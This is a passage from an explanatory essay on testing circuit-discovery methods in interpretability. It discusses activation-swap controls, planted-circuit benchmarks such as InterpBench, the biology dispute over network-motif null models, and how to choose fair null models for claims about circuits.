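The difference comes from the neurons' activations, which had a typical size of 2.53 but typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question. Setting a neuron to zero therefore changed its activation about 20 times as much as a swap did. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, a swap should move the margin by only about 1%. The rest of the model relies on the nearly constant signal these neurons supply. Selecting neurons by the effect of setting them to zero favours neurons like these, because it removes a large activation even when that activation barely varies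 between questions.

The same check gave a different result for the two-step questions in the paper's other experiment, such as the one about The Lion King. Values from unrelated questions lowered the margin by 85 to 92%, so those neurons do respond to the question. They were also specific to it. Copying in activations from a question's first step usually flipped the answer to the question the neurons were chosen for, but the same neurons cut the margin by only 9 to 18% on other questions.

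A drop in the margin after a swap doesn't show what the neurons represent, because the unfamiliar combination of activations may just disrupt the model. A stronger test is whether the answer changes to the one the swapped values should produce, as in an interchange intervention. The random comparison was also fairly weak here, since the experimenter drew only one random group for each question.

### Networks with a planted circuit

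Measuring how often a method finds a real mechanism requires networks whose mechanism is known. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Researchers therefore build networks around a circuit they choose.

One tool for this is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network follows the program by construction, but it is very different from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never represents several features in the same dimensions. A search method could succeed on it just because so few parts are active.

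Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. The collection contains 86 small models. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training procedure assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network, and combines three requirements:

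1. The network must give the right answers.
2. An interchange intervention on any step must have the same effect on the network's output as on the program's.
3. The same kind of swap in a component that has no step assigned to it must not change the network's output.

The third requirement is new in this method. Suppose a network with three units should compute 3x + 2 in its first unit. The first unit could do this correctly while the other two add x and −x to the output. The network would then meet the first two requirements, although its output also depends on units outside the planned circuit. Changing the second unit alone would change the output, which the third requirement penalises. For the 16 main models, training continued until all such swaps on a separate set of inputs gave the required result.

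On these 16 models and the IOI model, ACDC found the planted circuits clearly better than subnetwork probing over whole components, with a p-value of about 0.0004. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, while its simpler predecessor EAP did poorly. Methods are hard to rank this way on ordinary language models, because nobody knows the right answer. But each planted model is small and performs only one task, so success on it does not guarantee success on a model that performs thousands. The third requirement also allows components outside the planted circuit to add a constant to the output, as the 12 neurons in Qwen nearly did. Setting such a component to zero can change the answer even though it is not part of the planted mechanism.

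Planted circuits can also test the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from ten InterpBench circuits and four that other researchers had described in language models. They made same-sized variants by swapping between one and 75% of a circuit's parts for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the faithfulness score favoured the one whose answers matched the full model's less often on new prompts.

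When removed edges carried activations from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored better in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they carried zeros instead, such errors were often much more common. In one InterpBench task, the worse circuit scored better in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. The better-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

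The figures for zeros partly reflect how Geng and colleagues defined the better circuit. They always measured agreement on new prompts using activations from other prompts, which put a score based on zeros at a disadvantage. The constants that outside components may add could also have contributed. The comparison is fairer when both measurements used activations from other prompts. In those cases, when the worse circuit scored better, the difference in agreement was usually small, though it was at least 5 points in more than a thousand InterpBench pairs. Among circuits that four real search methods returned for the language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored better in 13 to 24% of pairs. A better search cannot correct such errors, because the better circuit would still score worse even if the search found it.

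### The dispute over network motifs

Biologists had a similar argument about null models two decades ago. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for small wiring patterns that occur unusually often in networks of genes, neurons, species and electronic parts. One network was part of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 252 neurons and 509 connections.

The null model was a shuffled network, made by repeatedly picking two connections, say from U to V and from X to Y, and replacing them with connections from U to Y and from X to V. Each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but the neurons it connects to become random. For tests of four-neuron patterns, the shuffled networks also kept the original count of each three-neuron pattern, so that a four-neuron pattern could not stand out merely because it contained a common three-neuron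 one.

| Pattern | Connections | Number in the worm | Number in shuffled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | X to Y and Z, Y to Z | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| Bi-fan | X to Z and W, Y to Z and W | 127 | 55 ± 13 |
| Bi-parallel | X to Y and Z, both of these to W | 227 | 35 ± 10 |

All three patterns were significantly more common in the worm. Milo and colleagues called such patterns motifs and suggested they might have a function. A feedforward loop, for example, could respond to persistent signals but not to brief ones.

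In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) objected that the shuffled networks left out the neurons' positions. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and two neighbours of the same neuron are likely to be close to each other, so they often connect too. Shuffling breaks up these local groups.

To show the effect, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with closer nodes more likely to be connected. This network had significantly more of all three patterns in the table than 2,000 shuffled versions of it, although no rule favoured any pattern. They also built networks in which new nodes were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many connections. Feedforward loops were either unusually common or unusually rare in these networks, depending on how they chose the direction of the connections, again without any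 selection for function.

Two members of the original team then worked out how many patterns distance alone produces. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, give formulas for nodes on a grid. If each node has k connections on average, ignoring their direction, a shuffled network contains about k³/6 triangles however large it is. In a two-dimensional network where the probability of a connection follows a bell curve of width R, the number is

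N k³ / (36πR²),

where N is the number of nodes. With 10,000 nodes, four connections per node and a width of five grid steps, that makes about 226 triangles, compared with 11 after shuffling. Any spatial network of this kind will have triangles as a motif if it is large enough.

But Itzkovitz and Alon also found that distance did not fully explain the worm's wiring. If connections have no preferred direction, their spatial model produces three feedforward loops for every loop in which the connections run in a circle. The worm has 22 feedforward loops for every circular one when all its connections are included. They also considered networks with a preferred direction, which have fewer circular loops, and concluded that geometry alone did not account for the motifs in real neuronal networks.

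Both sides were partly right. The excess over shuffled networks was real, but it was not evidence of selection for function, because a simple spatial rule also produced it. An excess over the spatial model does not prove selection either, since some other feature of how the worm grows could be responsible. When a null model fails to reproduce a pattern, this rules out only the explanation built into that model.

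### Too weak and too strong

A null model is too weak for a claim if it leaves out another feature that could produce the same result. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives an example with an artificial brain network and a measure of how easily its central regions can be stimulated. The network scored 3.02, significantly higher than random networks with the same number of connections per region, which had a median of 2.72 (p < 0.01). But it was not significantly different from random networks that also kept its division into densely connected groups, a well-known feature of the cortex. Those had a median of 3.00 (p = 0.36). In the paper's review of recent articles, 56% had at least one analysis whose null model was too weak in this way.

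A null model is too strong if it preserves the property that the claim is about. The shuffled networks used to test four-neuron patterns keep the exact number of each three-neuron pattern. If researchers used them to test feedforward loops, which are a three-neuron pattern, every shuffled network would have the same number of loops as the worm's network, and the p-value would be 1 however important the loops were.

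A random control can be too strong when the circuit is large, as in Gemma 2 2B. With 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks in the circuit, too few remain outside it to form a random group of the same size. Researchers could draw the group from the whole model instead, but any 24 blocks would include at least 22 of the circuit's, so removing them would do almost as much damage as removing the circuit. No fair random control exists for a group that makes up nearly all of its type, so researchers can only look for a smaller circuit or divide the components more finely.

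Trained embeddings can also make a null model too strong. One claim might be that a model has learned which words express approval. If the embeddings store that knowledge, a null model with the trained embeddings keeps it, and the trained model may score no higher even though the claim is true. The same null model suits the claim that the inner layers compute a sentence's sentiment.

### What a null for circuits should keep

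The grid networks were informative because they kept a feature that creates motifs without selection for function. A random circuit in the same trained model should likewise keep any property that could raise the discovered circuit's score whether or not that circuit is the model's mechanism. It should have complete paths, the same number of edges, the same number of components of each type in each layer, and activations of a similar size.

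Researchers could produce such circuits by exchanging the ends of edges, as in the shuffled worm networks, and skipping exchanges that would make an edge run backwards through the model. This would change the wiring but keep each component's number of edges within the circuit. If these circuits were as faithful as the original, the original's faithfulness would come from its choice of components, and its particular edges would explain little. This comparison would be especially useful for circuits that share most of their components but few edges, like the pair for IOI in GPT-2 Small.

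To test whether training on a task produced the circuit, researchers need to compare the trained model with null networks. A network with random weights lacks the mechanism, but it also lacks everything else that training produces, including grammar and a general ability to copy words, so a trained model may beat it because of those general abilities alone. A closer comparison would be a model trained in the same way on text without the regularity that the task depends on. For IOI, the trainer could edit the text so that nothing in a sentence indicates which of the two people is named next. The model could still learn grammar and copying, but nothing in its training would teach it to choose the right name.

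That null model would suit the claim that the circuit chooses between names, but it would be too strong for the claim that training produced heads that copy names, because the null model would probably have such heads too. Even a test at the 5% level would also require training about 20 more models, which is realistic only for small ones.
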